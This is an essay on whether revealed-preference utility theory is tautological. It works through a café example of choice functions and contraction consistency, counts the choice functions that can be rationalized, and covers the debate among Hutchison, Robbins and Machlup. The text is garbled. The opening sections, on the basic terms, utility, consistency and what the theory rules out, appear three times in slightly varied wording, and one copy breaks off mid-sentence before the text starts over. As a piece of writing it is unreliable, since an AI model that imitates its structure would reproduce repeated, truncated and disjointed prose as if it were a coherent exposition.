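# The tautology charge against revealed-preference utility theory

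## Choices, menus and rankings: the theory under attack

Economists use revealed-preference theory to infer what people prefer from what they choose. The American economist Paul Samuelson began the theory in 1938. Its central idea is that anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if they had ranked every possible option and then taken the highest-ranked one available. Economists usually represent the ranking with numbers, which they call utility, and say that people maximize it.

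The tautology charge is that revealed-preference utility theory explains nothing. Whatever a person does, an economist can afterwards supply a ranking with that act at the top, and a claim that fits every possible act gives no information about any of them. Critics have pressed the charge since the 1930s, and defenders have answered that the theory rules out a great deal. Both sides are partly right, but seeing where requires an exact statement of the theory.

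### The basic terms

Suppose a café sells coffee in three sizes. Each size is an *option*, something a chooser can take, under a stated description ("a medium coffee"). The *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion. It varies because the café sometimes runs out of one size of cup, so it might be small and large on Monday and all three sizes on Tuesday. The *domain* is the full list of options and of the menus that can be formed from them. Here it has three options and four menus, not counting menus with only one option, which leave nothing to decide.

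A *choice function* is a rule that specifies which option is chosen from each menu. "Ana takes a medium if there is one, and otherwise a small" is a choice function. It covers every menu in the domain, including those Ana has never faced, and it describes only her behaviour. In their textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), Osborne and Rubinstein explain that economists define choice separately from preference and then ask when the two are consistent.

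The theory represents preference as an *ordering*, a ranking of all the options that is complete (it compares any two of them) and transitive (if medium ranks above small and small above large, then medium ranks above large). A choice function is *rationalizable* if there is a single ordering under which the option chosen from each menu is the highest-ranked one on it. Ana's choice function is rationalizable by the ordering "medium, then small, then large" of the cups.

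In this theory, a person is rational if they choose as if they were following a ranking of the options, even if they have no ranking in mind. The ranking doesn't have to be sensible. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a person who always picks whatever causes the greatest pain is rational in this sense.

### Utility as a way of writing down an ordering

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options that rank higher. When the domain is finite, every ordering has one. To prove this, we give 1 to the lowest-ranked option (or options, if several tie), 2 to the lowest of those that remain, and so on until every option has a number. For Ana this yields large 1, small 2, medium 3. Conversely, any assignment of numbers to options produces a complete and transitive ranking, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as great as" is transitive.

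So "Ana maximizes utility" and "Ana chooses by one ordering" are the same statement. With infinitely many options, the equivalence also requires continuity, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* state. We could replace the utilities 1, 2, 3 with −17, 0 and 5,000 without changing any prediction, and Osborne and Rubinstein are explicit that preferences in this sense carry a ranking but no intensity of feeling. Utility in the modern theory only records that ranking, though critics often treat it as a hidden substance whose existence economists have failed to demonstrate. The claim that could be true or false is that one ordering covers all the menus.

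### Consistency from one menu to the next

One could check that claim by writing out every ordering and comparing each with the choices, but it is quicker to test for *contraction consistency*. This condition holds if a person who chooses an option from a menu still chooses it when other options drop out. If Ana takes the medium from all three sizes, she must also take it when the large cups run out. The condition is also known as Chernoff's condition or Sen's condition alpha.

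When a person picks exactly one option from every menu drawn from a finite set, their choices satisfy contraction consistency if and only if they are rationalizable, meaning that some ordering of the options fits every choice. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) traces the result to a 1971 paper by Amartya Sen. Rationalizable choices satisfy contraction consistency because the best of three cups is still the best of any two that include it. For the converse, the ordering puts first the option the person takes from the full set, second the one they take from what remains, and so on. The highest-ranked option on any menu was therefore chosen from a set containing everything on that menu, so by contraction consistency the person also chooses it from the menu.

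The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is Samuelson's own condition. If a person chooses x when y is available, they never choose y over x from another menu that contains both. The axiom forbids someone who takes a small when a medium is on offer from taking a medium on another day when a small is on offer. When people pick exactly one option and we see every menu, the weak axiom and contraction consistency exclude the same behaviour. The two conditions differ if a person can regard several options as equally choosable. Suppose Carla would happily take either a small or a medium when those are the only two, but insists on the small when there is also a large. She satisfies contraction consistency but violates the weak axiom. In the general framework of *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu 2009), the weak axiom is the stronger condition.

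Allowing ties can also easily empty the theory of content by accident. If the ordering may rank all three cups as equally good, and the chosen cup only has to be *a* best one, every choice function is rationalizable. Osborne and Rubinstein prevent this by requiring the chosen option to be the unique best on its menu. The counts below use the same rule.

### What the theory rules out

The *empirical content* of a theory is the set of possible observations that it rules out. For any theory of choice, *Choice and Market Design* (2021) frames the question as whether any observable patterns of choice are inconsistent with the theory. For the café, we can answer this by counting.

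There are three menus of two cups and one menu of three. Choosing one cup from each menu gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. There are six ways to rank three cups without ties. Each ranking produces a different choice function, because any two rankings disagree about some pair of cups and so lead to different choices when only that pair is on offer. Therefore 6 of the 24 choice functions fit an ordering and 18 do not.

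Ben's choices follow one of the eighteen patterns that no ranking can produce. He avoids extremes, so he takes the middle size when there are three, and he takes the smaller when there are only two. Osborne and Rubinstein analyse the same rule for a voter who always picks the median candidate. Here are all of Ben's choices beside Ana's.

| Menu | Ana takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| small, medium | medium | small |
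| small, large | small | small |
| medium, large | medium | medium |
| small, medium, large | medium | medium |

They differ on only one menu, but that is enough to rule out any single ordering for Ben's choices. His choice from all three cups requires medium at the top, while his choice from small and medium requires small above medium. Ben violates contraction consistency because he picks the medium from the full menu but switches to the small when the large, which he had not chosen, is removed.

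Twelve of the eighteen excluded functions resemble Ben's. The choices from pairs fit a ranking, but the choice from all three cups is not the one ranked first. In the other six, the choices from pairs form a cycle, with small chosen over medium, medium over large and large over small, or the reverse. These six are excluded whatever the person chooses from the full menu.

The three-cup test is not demanding, since someone who picked at random from each menu would pass it one time in four. It quickly becomes stricter as options are added. With four options there are six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions. Only 24 of them, or one in 864, fit an ordering. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) carry the calculation further in *Bounded rationality is rare*. With five options there are about 310 billion choice functions, and roughly 4 in ten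 billion fit an ordering.

These figures depend on seeing the person choose from every menu. If we watch Ben once, in front of all three cups, any choice he makes fits two of the six orderings, and the theory excludes nothing. If we see only his choices from the three pairs, six of the eight possible patterns fit. Content comes from menus that overlap, and the less they overlap the less there is. (For purchases at market prices, where budgets may hardly overlap at all, the allowed share can be much larger; *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) measures it by a method that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991.)

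Real people do make patterns of choices that the theory excludes. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 people online to choose between camera A, which had the better rating, and camera B, which had more megapixels, and 52% chose B. When the question also listed camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, the share choosing B rose to 68%. Provided the people answering the two questions were alike, one ordering per person cannot produce this result, because adding an option cannot raise the share choosing B. In their separate questionnaire, which asked people to compare holiday packages two at a time, only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses were free of any violation of transitivity. Those responses were stated preferences with nothing at stake, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

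## Choices, menus and rankings: the theory under attack

Economists use revealed-preference theory to work out what people prefer from what they choose. The American economist Paul Samuelson began it in 1938. Its central idea is that anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if they had ranked all the possible options and then taken the highest-ranked one available. Economists usually represent the ranking with numbers, which they call utility, and say that people maximize it.

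The tautology charge is the objection that revealed-preference utility theory explains nothing, because whatever a person does, an economist can afterwards supply a ranking with that act at the top. A claim that fits every possible act gives no information about any of them. Critics have made this objection since the 1930s, and defenders have replied that the theory rules out a great deal. Judging between them requires an exact statement of the theory.

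### The basic terms

Suppose a café sells coffee in three sizes. Each size is an *option*, something a chooser can take, under a stated description ("a medium coffee"). The *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion. It varies because the café sometimes runs out of one size of cup, so it might offer small and large on Monday and all three sizes on Tuesday. The *domain* is the full list of options and of the menus one can form from them. Here it has three options and four menus, excluding single-option menus, which leave nothing to decide.

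A *choice function* is a rule that gives, for each menu, the option chosen from it. For example, Ana's choice function might be to take a medium if there is one, and otherwise a small. The function covers every menu in the domain, including those Ana has never faced, and describes only her behaviour. Osborne and Rubinstein explain in their textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) that economists define choice separately from preference and then ask when the two are consistent.

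The theory represents preference as an *ordering*, a ranking of all the options that is complete (it compares any two of them) and transitive (if medium ranks above small and small above large, then medium ranks above large). A choice function is *rationalizable* when a single ordering ranks the option chosen from each menu above everything else on that menu. Ana's choice function is rationalizable by the ordering "medium, then small, then large."

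Someone's choices can be rationalizable even if they have no ranking in mind, as long as they behave as if they followed one. The ranking does not have to be sensible either. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a person who always picks whatever causes the greatest pain is rational in this sense.

### Utility as a way of writing down an ordering

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options that rank higher. When the domain is finite, every ordering has one. It can be built by assigning 1 to the lowest-ranked option (or options, if several tie), 2 to the lowest of those that remain, and so on until none are left. For Ana this gives large 1, small 2 and medium 3. Conversely, any assignment of numbers to options produces a complete and transitive ranking, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as great as" is transitive.

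So "Ana maximizes utility" and "Ana chooses by one ordering" are the same statement. We could replace 1, 2, 3 with −17, 0 and 5,000 without changing any prediction, and Osborne and Rubinstein say explicitly that preferences in this sense carry a ranking and no intensity of feeling. (With infinitely many options, the equivalence also requires continuity, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* state.) Utility here only records the ordering, so economists don't have to demonstrate that it exists as a hidden substance. The claim that could be true or false is that one ordering accounts for Ana's choices from all the menus.

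### Consistency from one menu to the next

One could check that claim by comparing every possible ordering with the choices, but it is quicker to test for *contraction consistency*, also known as Chernoff's condition or Sen's condition alpha. This condition requires that if a person chooses an option from a menu, they still choose it when other options drop out. If Ana takes the medium from all three sizes, she must also take it when the large cups run out.

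When a person picks exactly one option from every menu in a finite domain, their choices satisfy contraction consistency if and only if they are rationalizable. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) attributes this result to a 1971 paper by the economist Amartya Sen. Rationalizable choices satisfy contraction consistency because, for example, the best of three cups is still the best of any two that include it. For the converse, we can list the option the person takes from the full set, then the one they take from the remainder, and so on until every option is listed. On any menu, the highest-listed option is one the person took from a set containing everything on that menu, so by contraction consistency they take it from the menu too. The list is therefore an ordering that fits every choice.

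Under the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, Samuelson's own condition, a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y over x from another menu that contains both. Someone who takes a small when the café also has mediums breaks the axiom if they take a medium on another day when it also has smalls. When people pick exactly one option and we see every menu, the weak axiom and contraction consistency exclude the same behaviour. The two conditions differ if we let a person regard several options as equally choosable. Suppose Carla would happily take either a small or a medium when those are the only two sizes, but insists on the small when there is also a large. She satisfies contraction consistency but breaks the weak axiom. The weak axiom is the stronger condition in the general framework of *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009).

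Allowing ties can also accidentally strip the theory of empirical content. If the ordering may rank all three cups as equally good, and the chosen cup only has to be *a* best one, every choice function is rationalizable. Osborne and Rubinstein prevent this by requiring the chosen option to be the unique best on its menu, and the counts below follow the same rule.

### What the theory rules out

The *empirical content* of a theory is the set of possible observations that it rules out. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) defines a theory of choice as *falsifiable* if some observable patterns of choice are inconsistent with it. In the café example, we can check whether the theory is falsifiable by counting the patterns of choice it rules out.

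There are three menus of two cups, with two possible choices from each, and one menu of three cups, with three possible choices. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. There are six ways to rank three cups without ties. Each ranking produces a different choice function, because any two rankings order some pair of cups differently and so lead to different choices when only that pair is on offer. So 6 of the 24 choice functions fit an ordering and 18 do not.

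Ben has one of the eighteen. He avoids extremes, so he takes the middle of three sizes and the smaller of two. Osborne and Rubinstein analyse the same rule for someone who always picks the median political candidate. Here are all of Ben's choices beside Ana's.

| Menu | Ana takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| small, medium | medium | small |
| small, large | small | small |
| medium, large | medium | medium |
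| small, medium, large | medium | medium |

Their choices differ on only one menu, but that is enough to make Ben's inconsistent with any ordering. His choice of medium from all three cups requires an ordering with medium at the top, but his choice of small from small and medium requires small above medium. He switches from medium to small when large is removed, even though he did not choose large when it was available.

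Twelve of the eighteen excluded functions resemble Ben's. The choices from pairs fit a ranking, but the choice from all three cups is not the one that ranking puts first. In the other six, the choices from pairs form a cycle, with small chosen over medium, medium over large and large over small, or the reverse. No ranking fits these six, whatever the person chooses from the full menu.

With three cups the test is fairly easy to pass, since someone who picked at random from each menu would pass it one time in four. It gets much harder as the number of options grows. With four options there are six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions, and only 24 of them, one in 864, fit an ordering. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) extend the calculation in *Bounded rationality is rare*. With five options there are about 310 billion choice functions,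 of which roughly 4 in ten billion are rationalizable.

These figures depend on seeing the person choose from every menu. If we watch Ben once, in front of all three cups, any choice he makes fits two of the six orderings, and the theory excludes nothing. If we see only his choices from the three pairs, six of the eight possible patterns fit. Content comes from menus that overlap. (For purchases at market prices the allowed share can be much larger than a quarter; *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) measures it by a method that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991.)

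People sometimes make choices that the theory rules out. Osborne and Rubinstein asked roughly 1,300 people online to choose between camera A, which had the better rating, and camera B, which had more megapixels; 52% took B. When the question also listed camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, 68% took B. If the people answering the two questions were alike and each followed one ordering, B's share could not have risen, because adding an option can only lower that share or leave it unchanged. So when the options are described in everyday terms, the theory is refutable, and some of the evidence goes against it.

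### Four complaints under one word

The tautology charge survives the count of 6 in 24 partly because critics use "tautology" for at least four different complaints, and the count is a better reply to some of them than to others.

One is that the theory is **true by definition**. If "Ana prefers the medium" only means "Ana takes the medium", then "people choose what they prefer" is true in the way that "bachelors are unmarried" is true. The complaint is older than revealed preference. The historian Lord Macaulay, in a passage that opens the article *Macaulay’s Problem*, wrote of the doctrine that men always act from self-interest that it means only that "men, if they can, will do as they choose". Narrow the meaning of self-interest so as to leave out some motive, he added, and the doctrine stops being empty but also stops being true. Against the slogan this seems to me

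## Choices, menus and rankings: the theory under attack

Economists use revealed-preference theory to infer what people prefer from what they choose. The American economist Paul Samuelson began it in 1938. Its central idea is that anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if they had ranked all possible options and then taken the highest-ranked one available. Economists usually represent the ranking with numbers, which they call utility, and say that people maximize it.

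The tautology charge is that revealed-preference utility theory explains nothing. Whatever a person does, an economist can afterwards supply a ranking with that act at the top, and a claim that fits every possible act gives no information about any of them. Critics have made this charge since the 1930s, and defenders have answered that the theory rules out a great deal. Judging between them requires an exact statement of the theory.

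### The basic terms

A café sells coffee in three sizes. Each size is an *option*, something a chooser can take, under a stated description such as "a medium coffee". The *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion. It varies because the café sometimes runs out of one size of cup, so the menu might be small and large on Monday and all three sizes on Tuesday. The *domain* is the full list of options and of the menus that can be formed from them. Here it has three options and four menus, excluding single-option menus, which leave nothing to decide.

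A *choice function* is a rule that gives, for each menu, the option chosen from it. "Ana takes a medium if there is one, and otherwise a small" is a choice function. It covers every menu in the domain, including those Ana has never faced, and it describes only her behaviour. As Osborne and Rubinstein explain in their textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), economists define choice separately from preference and then ask when the two are consistent.

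The theory represents preference as an *ordering*, a ranking of all the options that is complete (it compares any two of them) and transitive (if medium ranks above small and small above large, then medium ranks above large). A choice function is *rationalizable* if a single ordering puts the chosen option at the top of every menu. Ana's is rationalizable by the ordering "medium, then small, then large."

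A person's choices are "rationalizable" as long as the person behaves as if they followed a ranking, whether or not they have it in mind. The ranking doesn't have to be sensible either. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a person who always picks whatever causes the greatest pain is rational in this sense.

### Utility as a way of writing down an ordering

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options that rank higher. Every ordering of a finite domain has one. To prove this, we can construct one by giving 1 to the lowest-ranked option (or options, if several tie), 2 to the lowest of those that remain, and so on. For Ana, this gives large 1, small 2 and medium 3. Conversely, any assignment of numbers to options produces a complete and transitive ranking, because any two numbers are comparable and "at least as great as" is transitive.

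So "Ana maximizes utility" and "Ana chooses by one ordering" are the same statement. We could replace 1, 2, 3 by −17, 0 and 5,000 without changing a single prediction, and Osborne and Rubinstein state explicitly that preferences in this sense carry a ranking and no intensity of feeling. With infinitely many options, the equivalence also requires continuity, according to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*. Utility here only records the ordering, so the charge fails if it treats utility as a hidden substance whose existence economists have failed to demonstrate. Only the claim that one ordering covers all the menus could be true or false.

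### Consistency from one menu to the next

One could check that claim by writing out every ordering and comparing each with the choices, but it is quicker to test for *contraction consistency*. This condition requires that a person who chooses an option from a menu still chooses it when other options are removed. If Ana takes the medium from all three sizes, she must also take it when the large cups run out. The condition is also called Chernoff's condition or Sen's condition alpha.

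If a person picks exactly one option from every menu in a finite domain, their choices are rationalizable exactly when they satisfy contraction consistency. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) attributes the result to a 1971 paper by the economist Amartya Sen. One direction is immediate, since the best of three cups is still the best of any two that include it. For the other direction, we can rank the options by putting the person's choice from the full set first, their choice from the remaining options second, and so on. The highest-ranked option on any menu was chosen from a set containing the whole menu, so by contraction consistency the person also chooses it from that menu. The ranking therefore fits every choice.

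The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is Samuelson's own condition. It says that if a person chooses x when y is available, they never choose y over x from another menu that contains both. Someone who takes a small when the café also has mediums would violate it by taking a medium on another day when smalls are available. When people pick exactly one option and we see their choice from every menu, the weak axiom and contraction consistency exclude the same behaviour. The two conditions differ if a person can regard several options as equally choosable. Suppose Carla would take either a small or a medium when only those are available, but insists on the small when there is also a large. She satisfies contraction consistency but violates the weak axiom. In the general framework of *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009), the weak axiom is the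 stronger condition.

Allowing ties is also an easy way to make the theory empty by accident. If the ordering can rank all three cups as equally good, and the chosen cup only has to be one of the best, every choice function is rationalizable. Osborne and Rubinstein prevent this by requiring the chosen option to be the unique best on its menu, and the counts below follow the same rule.

### What the theory rules out

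The *empirical content* of a theory is the set of possible observations it rules out. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) defines a theory of choice as falsifiable if some observable patterns of choice are inconsistent with it. In the café example, we can check whether the theory is falsifiable by counting such patterns.

Three cups give three menus of two cups, with two possible choices from each, and one menu of three cups, with three possible choices. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. There are six ways to rank three cups without ties. Each ranking produces a different choice function, because any two rankings order some pair of cups differently and so lead to different choices when only that pair is on offer. So 6 of the 24 choice functions fit a ranking and 18 do not.

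Ben's choices follow one of the eighteen patterns. He avoids extremes, so he takes the middle size, or the smaller when there are only two. Osborne and Rubinstein analyse the same rule for someone who always picks the median political candidate. Here are all of Ben's choices beside Ana's.

| Menu | Ana takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| small, medium | medium | small |
| small, large | small | small |
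| medium, large | medium | medium |
| small, medium, large | medium | medium |

They differ on only one menu, but that difference means no ordering fits Ben's choices. His choice from all three cups requires medium to rank highest, while his choice from small and medium requires small to rank above medium. He switches from medium to small when the large cups are unavailable, although he would not have chosen a large anyway.

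Twelve of the eighteen excluded functions resemble Ben's, in that the choices from pairs fit a ranking but the choice from all three is not the top-ranked cup. In the other six, the choices from pairs form a cycle, with small chosen over medium, medium over large and large over small, or the reverse. No ranking fits these six, whatever the person chooses from the full menu.

A test with three cups is fairly lax, since someone who picked at random from each menu would pass it one time in four. The test quickly becomes stricter as the number of options grows. Four options give six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions, and only 24 of them, one in 864, fit an ordering. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) takes the calculation further. With five options there are about 310 billion choice functions, of which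 roughly 4 in ten billion are rationalizable.

These figures depend on seeing the person choose from every menu. If we watch Ben once, in front of all three cups, any choice he makes fits two of the six orderings, and the theory excludes nothing. If we see only his choices from the three pairs, six of the eight possible patterns fit. Content comes from menus that overlap. (For purchases at market prices the allowed share can be much larger than a quarter; *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) measures it by a method that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991.)

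People do sometimes choose in ways the theory excludes. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 people online to choose between camera A, with the better rating, and camera B, with more megapixels; 52% took B. When the question also listed camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, the share taking B rose to 68%. If the people answering the two questions were alike and each followed one ordering, adding C could have drawn people away from B but not towards it. So when the options are described in everyday terms, the theory is refutable, and some of the evidence goes against it.

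### Four complaints under one word

The tautology charge persists partly because critics use "tautology" for at least four different complaints, and the count of 6 in 24 is a better reply to some of them than to others.

One complaint is that the theory is true by definition. If "Ana prefers the medium" only means "Ana takes the medium", then "people choose what they prefer" is true in the way that "bachelors are unmarried" is true. The historian Lord Macaulay had earlier written, in a passage that opens the article *Macaulay's Problem*, that the doctrine that men always act from self-interest means only that "men, if they can, will do as they choose". If self-interest is narrowed to leave out some motive, he added, the doctrine is no longer empty, but it is no longer true either. The complaint succeeds against the slogan that people choose what they prefer, but it does not refute the claim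 that one ordering covers all the menus. Ben also takes what he "prefers" on each occasion, in this thin sense, and no ordering fits his choices.

Other critics say that the theory is impossible to refute, which is a point about evidence rather than the meaning of words. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson argues in an essay for Evonomics that utility maximization is not a tautology, because it is potentially false, but that no behaviour could count against it. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, notes that experiments have falsified the claim that people maximize visible payoffs such as money. He argues that experiments cannot falsify the claim that people maximize utility, because nobody can observe utility. That argument is not sufficient, since nobody observes Ben's utility either and his four choices still rule out every ordering of the cups. Hodgson needs the further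 point that no one can establish inconsistency "without qualification", and this depends on how one describes the cups.

Critics also complain that economists have no evidence for preferences apart from the choices that preferences are supposed to explain. Economists say Ana took the medium because she ranks it highest, but they know she ranks it highest only because she took it. The Austrian school of economics openly accepts this. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) treats the record of choices as the only access to a person's ranking, and follows the economist Murray Rothbard in declining to assume that the ranking stays constant from one choice to the next. On those terms, Ben's four choices express four rankings at four moments, so they do not conflict. Samuelson's successors do assume that the ranking stays constant, which lets them make predictions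 that could turn out to be wrong. Having seen Ana take the medium from three cups, they must predict that she will take it from both smaller menus that contain it. Their theory is therefore not fully circular, though saying that she ranks the medium highest still explains little about why she took it.

The last complaint, rescue by redescription, challenges the count itself. An economist can say that a medium coffee between two other sizes is a different option from a medium that is the larger of two. If the economist describes Ben's cups by position and ranks "the middle one" first (counting the smaller of two as the middle), a single ordering fits everything Ben does. Osborne and Rubinstein carry out this repair for their median chooser, and they state the assumption behind every choice function, that an option is the same in every menu where it appears. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point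 out that an economist must list the options before stating contraction consistency, so a violation refutes only the joint hypothesis that the list captures what the person cares about and that the person chooses consistently over it. An economist can always keep the second part by giving up the first, and if the description of each option includes the whole menu, a violation becomes logically impossible. The figure of 6 in 24 thus holds only for someone who has already decided that Monday's small coffee and Tuesday's are the same option, and critics object that the definition of an ordering gives no rule for deciding that.

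## Hutchison's charge that pure economic theory is tautological

In the 1930s the English economist Terence Hutchison (1912–2007) charged that all pure economic theory, including utility theory, was tautological. He wrote a three-page paper, *A Note on Tautologies and the Nature of Economic Theory* (1935), while attending lectures at the London School of Economics. According to O'Brien's memoir *Terence Wilmot Hutchison* (2009), the paper's main target was the approach of Lionel Robbins, a professor at the School, who discussed a draft with Hutchison on friendly terms.

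Robbins had published *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* in 1932. Scholars often credit the book with bringing Austrian theory and method into English economics, as Howson (2020) notes in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*. It also contains what is still the most widely used definition of economics, the study of how people pursue their ends with scarce means that have alternative uses. Robbins held that economists deduce their conclusions from a few postulates, which rest on facts of experience too simple to dispute. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises went further, holding that the basic assumptions are truths of reason and that experience can neither confirm nor refute an economic theorem. Hutchison opposed both men, so he had to explain what could be wrong with a theory whose conclusions are certain.

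### Theorems that follow from definitions

Hutchison's answer drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Terence W. Hutchison (1912-2007)* (Almenar, 2012) recounts that he read Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* and befriended some of Wittgenstein's students. In the *Tractatus*, a tautology is a statement that is true whatever the facts are. For example, "it is raining or it is not raining" gives no information about the weather.

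Hutchison argued that much of pure economic theory is tautological. Suppose an economist defines a perfectly competitive firm as one that can sell any amount without affecting the price, and then proves that such a firm earns the market price on each extra unit it sells. A firm that earns less than that on an extra unit is not perfectly competitive, so it doesn't refute the theorem. Because the theorem follows from the definition, no observable event could conflict with it, and it can't help anyone predict how a particular firm will fare.

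Hutchison developed the argument in his book *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory* (1938). He required the propositions of a science to be testable, or to lead by logical or mathematical deduction to propositions that are. A test had to be conceivable, but it did not have to be possible with existing means. He took the word "falsifiable" from Karl Popper's *Logik der Forschung* (1934), and O'Brien says he was the first English economist to read that book.

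Hutchison accepted tautologies as such but objected when economists presented them as knowledge of causes. O'Brien compares Hutchison's view of theoretical models with David Hume's view of mathematics, as legitimate but tautological work. Friedrich Hayek, whose lectures Hutchison attended in London, partly agreed. Hayek's *Economics and Knowledge* (1937) argues that the formal analysis of equilibrium consists essentially of tautologies, and that economists can learn about causes from it only by adding definite statements about how people acquire and pass on knowledge.

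### Maximizing, and what people expect

Hutchison used the name "Fundamental Assumption" for the rule of rational conduct, usually some form of maximization, that economists adopt before observing how people behave. According to Almenar, he found that every version of it includes the hypothesis that people's expectations are perfectly correct.

A hypothetical example shows why expectations matter. A café owner must decide each evening how many croissants to order for the next day. If she knows exactly how many she will sell, "she maximizes her profit" implies one number, and any other order would refute it. If she doesn't know, the statement implies a number only when we add what she expects. Anyone free to supply her expectations after seeing her order can fit any order, since forty is the best order for an owner who expects to sell forty.

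With perfect foresight, then, the assumption has content but does not describe any real person. Hutchison wrote that it "assumes most or all economic problems out of existence". Without perfect foresight, he argued, it no longer determines an equilibrium. His example was a market with two sellers, each of whom has to guess what the other will do. He concluded that the Fundamental Assumption is a definition and can yield only tautologies, so economists cannot use it to work out how business owners respond to an unforeseen price change. They would have to find out by observation, however poor the available studies were.

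The croissant case supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the maximization postulate is empty as long as the owner's expectations are unrestricted. An economist who had the owner's written sales forecasts could combine them with the postulate and get a prediction that might fail. Hutchison showed that maximization has no content by itself, which leaves open how much it has when combined with other claims.

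Hutchison later put the point more bluntly, charging that "people maximize" is a disguised definition, meaning only that they maximize what they maximize. The economist Alan Sweezy had said much the same about Irving Fisher's dictum that each individual acts as he desires, which Sweezy thought amounted to saying that each individual acts as he acts.

### "Other things equal"

Hutchison's most detailed argument concerns the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things equal", which economists attach to most of their laws. His example is the law that, other things equal, people demand less of a good if its price rises. The Old Canard's *The "Ceteris Paribus" Assumption* (2014) reprints the passage from Hutchison's 1938 book.

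Hutchison asked whether the law of demand is an empirical generalization, which could be false, or what he called an "analytical-tautological" proposition, which could not. Without the "other things being equal" clause, the law is plainly empirical and sometimes false. Economists add the clause to protect the law from exceptions. If they list the things that have to stay equal, someone can check whether those things did stay equal and whether demand fell. Usually they give no list, so the only way to find out whether other things were equal is to see whether demand fell, which is circular. For instance, economists had long known that poor people sometimes buy more bread when its price rises. Anyone who counts this as a case where "other things" changed can keep the law whatever happens. Hutchison remarked that the clause, used this way, would serve just as well to defend the opposite law,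 that a rise in price increases demand.

Hutchison found the same problem in John Maynard Keynes, who contrasted two propositions about what happens, other things equal, when people become less willing to spend. One was that investment will rise, and the other was that employment will fall. Hutchison pointed out that both can be true by arithmetic. In the first, total spending is held equal, so if people spend less on consumption, investment must rise. In the second, employment in making capital goods is held equal, so a loss of jobs in making consumption goods lowers total employment. On that reading the two propositions do not contrast, because neither is about what actually happens when people spend less.

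Hutchison thought that a statement's wording alone does not settle whether it is empirical. Chemists presumably discovered by experiment that gases expand when warmed. Suppose they now found a substance that passed every other test for a gas but did not expand. They could give up the law, or they could say that the substance is not a gas because gases expand by definition. If they always chose the second response, the law would be a definition, "always true because it was not allowed to be false". Only an apparent counterexample like this shows whether the law is empirical or a definition.

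Hutchison proposed that economists attach the ceteris paribus clause only to generalizations they have found true in a large percentage of cases, and only when they can describe the exceptions clearly.

### Whether assumptions need tests of their own

Fritz Machlup, an economist who had written his dissertation under Mises, replied in 1955 with *The Problem of Verification in Economics*. He placed himself between two extremes, the apriorism of writers like Mises and an "ultra-empiricism" for which he used Hutchison as the example.

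Machlup held that an economist tests a hypothesis by deducing the consequences of it and its accompanying factual assumptions, then comparing them with observation. A hypothesis that escapes contradiction is accepted only provisionally. Machlup denied that basic assumptions such as maximization need a separate test. He cited John Stuart Mill, who wanted economists to compare their predicted results with actual ones but did not ask them to test the assumptions directly. Machlup thought that confidence in a hypothesis depends less on direct tests than on its place in a larger system of hypotheses, and he treated the most basic hypotheses as rules of procedure.

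Hutchison replied in 1956 that he had only ever required assumptions to be testable either directly or indirectly, through the propositions that follow from them. His 1938 book supports this. He also objected that Machlup relied on misleading comparisons with physics, and suspected him of trying to make Mises's doctrine respectable. In his rejoinder, Machlup called Hutchison a "reluctant ultra-empiricist" and argued that he still refused to accept a joint test of several hypotheses as a test of each one.

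Machlup was right that an assumption can be tested through its consequences, provided it has some. The assumption that a café maximizes its money profit implies, for example, that the café will not respond to a higher cost per cup by cutting its price. The assumption that the café maximizes something has no such consequence until we specify what it maximizes, and if the prediction then fails, we can specify something else and keep the postulate. Indirect testing therefore does not help with the version of the postulate that Hutchison called a definition.

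Machlup also conceded that when a prediction holds only with "other things equal", and nobody can check all those other things, the theory behind it "cannot be disconfirmed whatever the outcome observed" (quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2015). He therefore thought that tests of most economic theories are closer to illustrations than to controlled experiments. Hutchison had made the same observation seventeen years earlier, but he considered it a fault that economists could do something about.

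Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, gave a better reason for checking assumptions than Hutchison had. He distinguished "auxiliary" assumptions about the conditions of a test, such as that other things stayed equal, from "generative" assumptions, such as profit maximization, from which economists derive the hypothesis they are testing. A false auxiliary assumption makes the test result weaker evidence whether or not the prediction succeeded, while a false generative assumption reduces the support that a successful prediction gives the hypothesis. Checking an assumption directly is therefore useful even when its consequences can also be tested.

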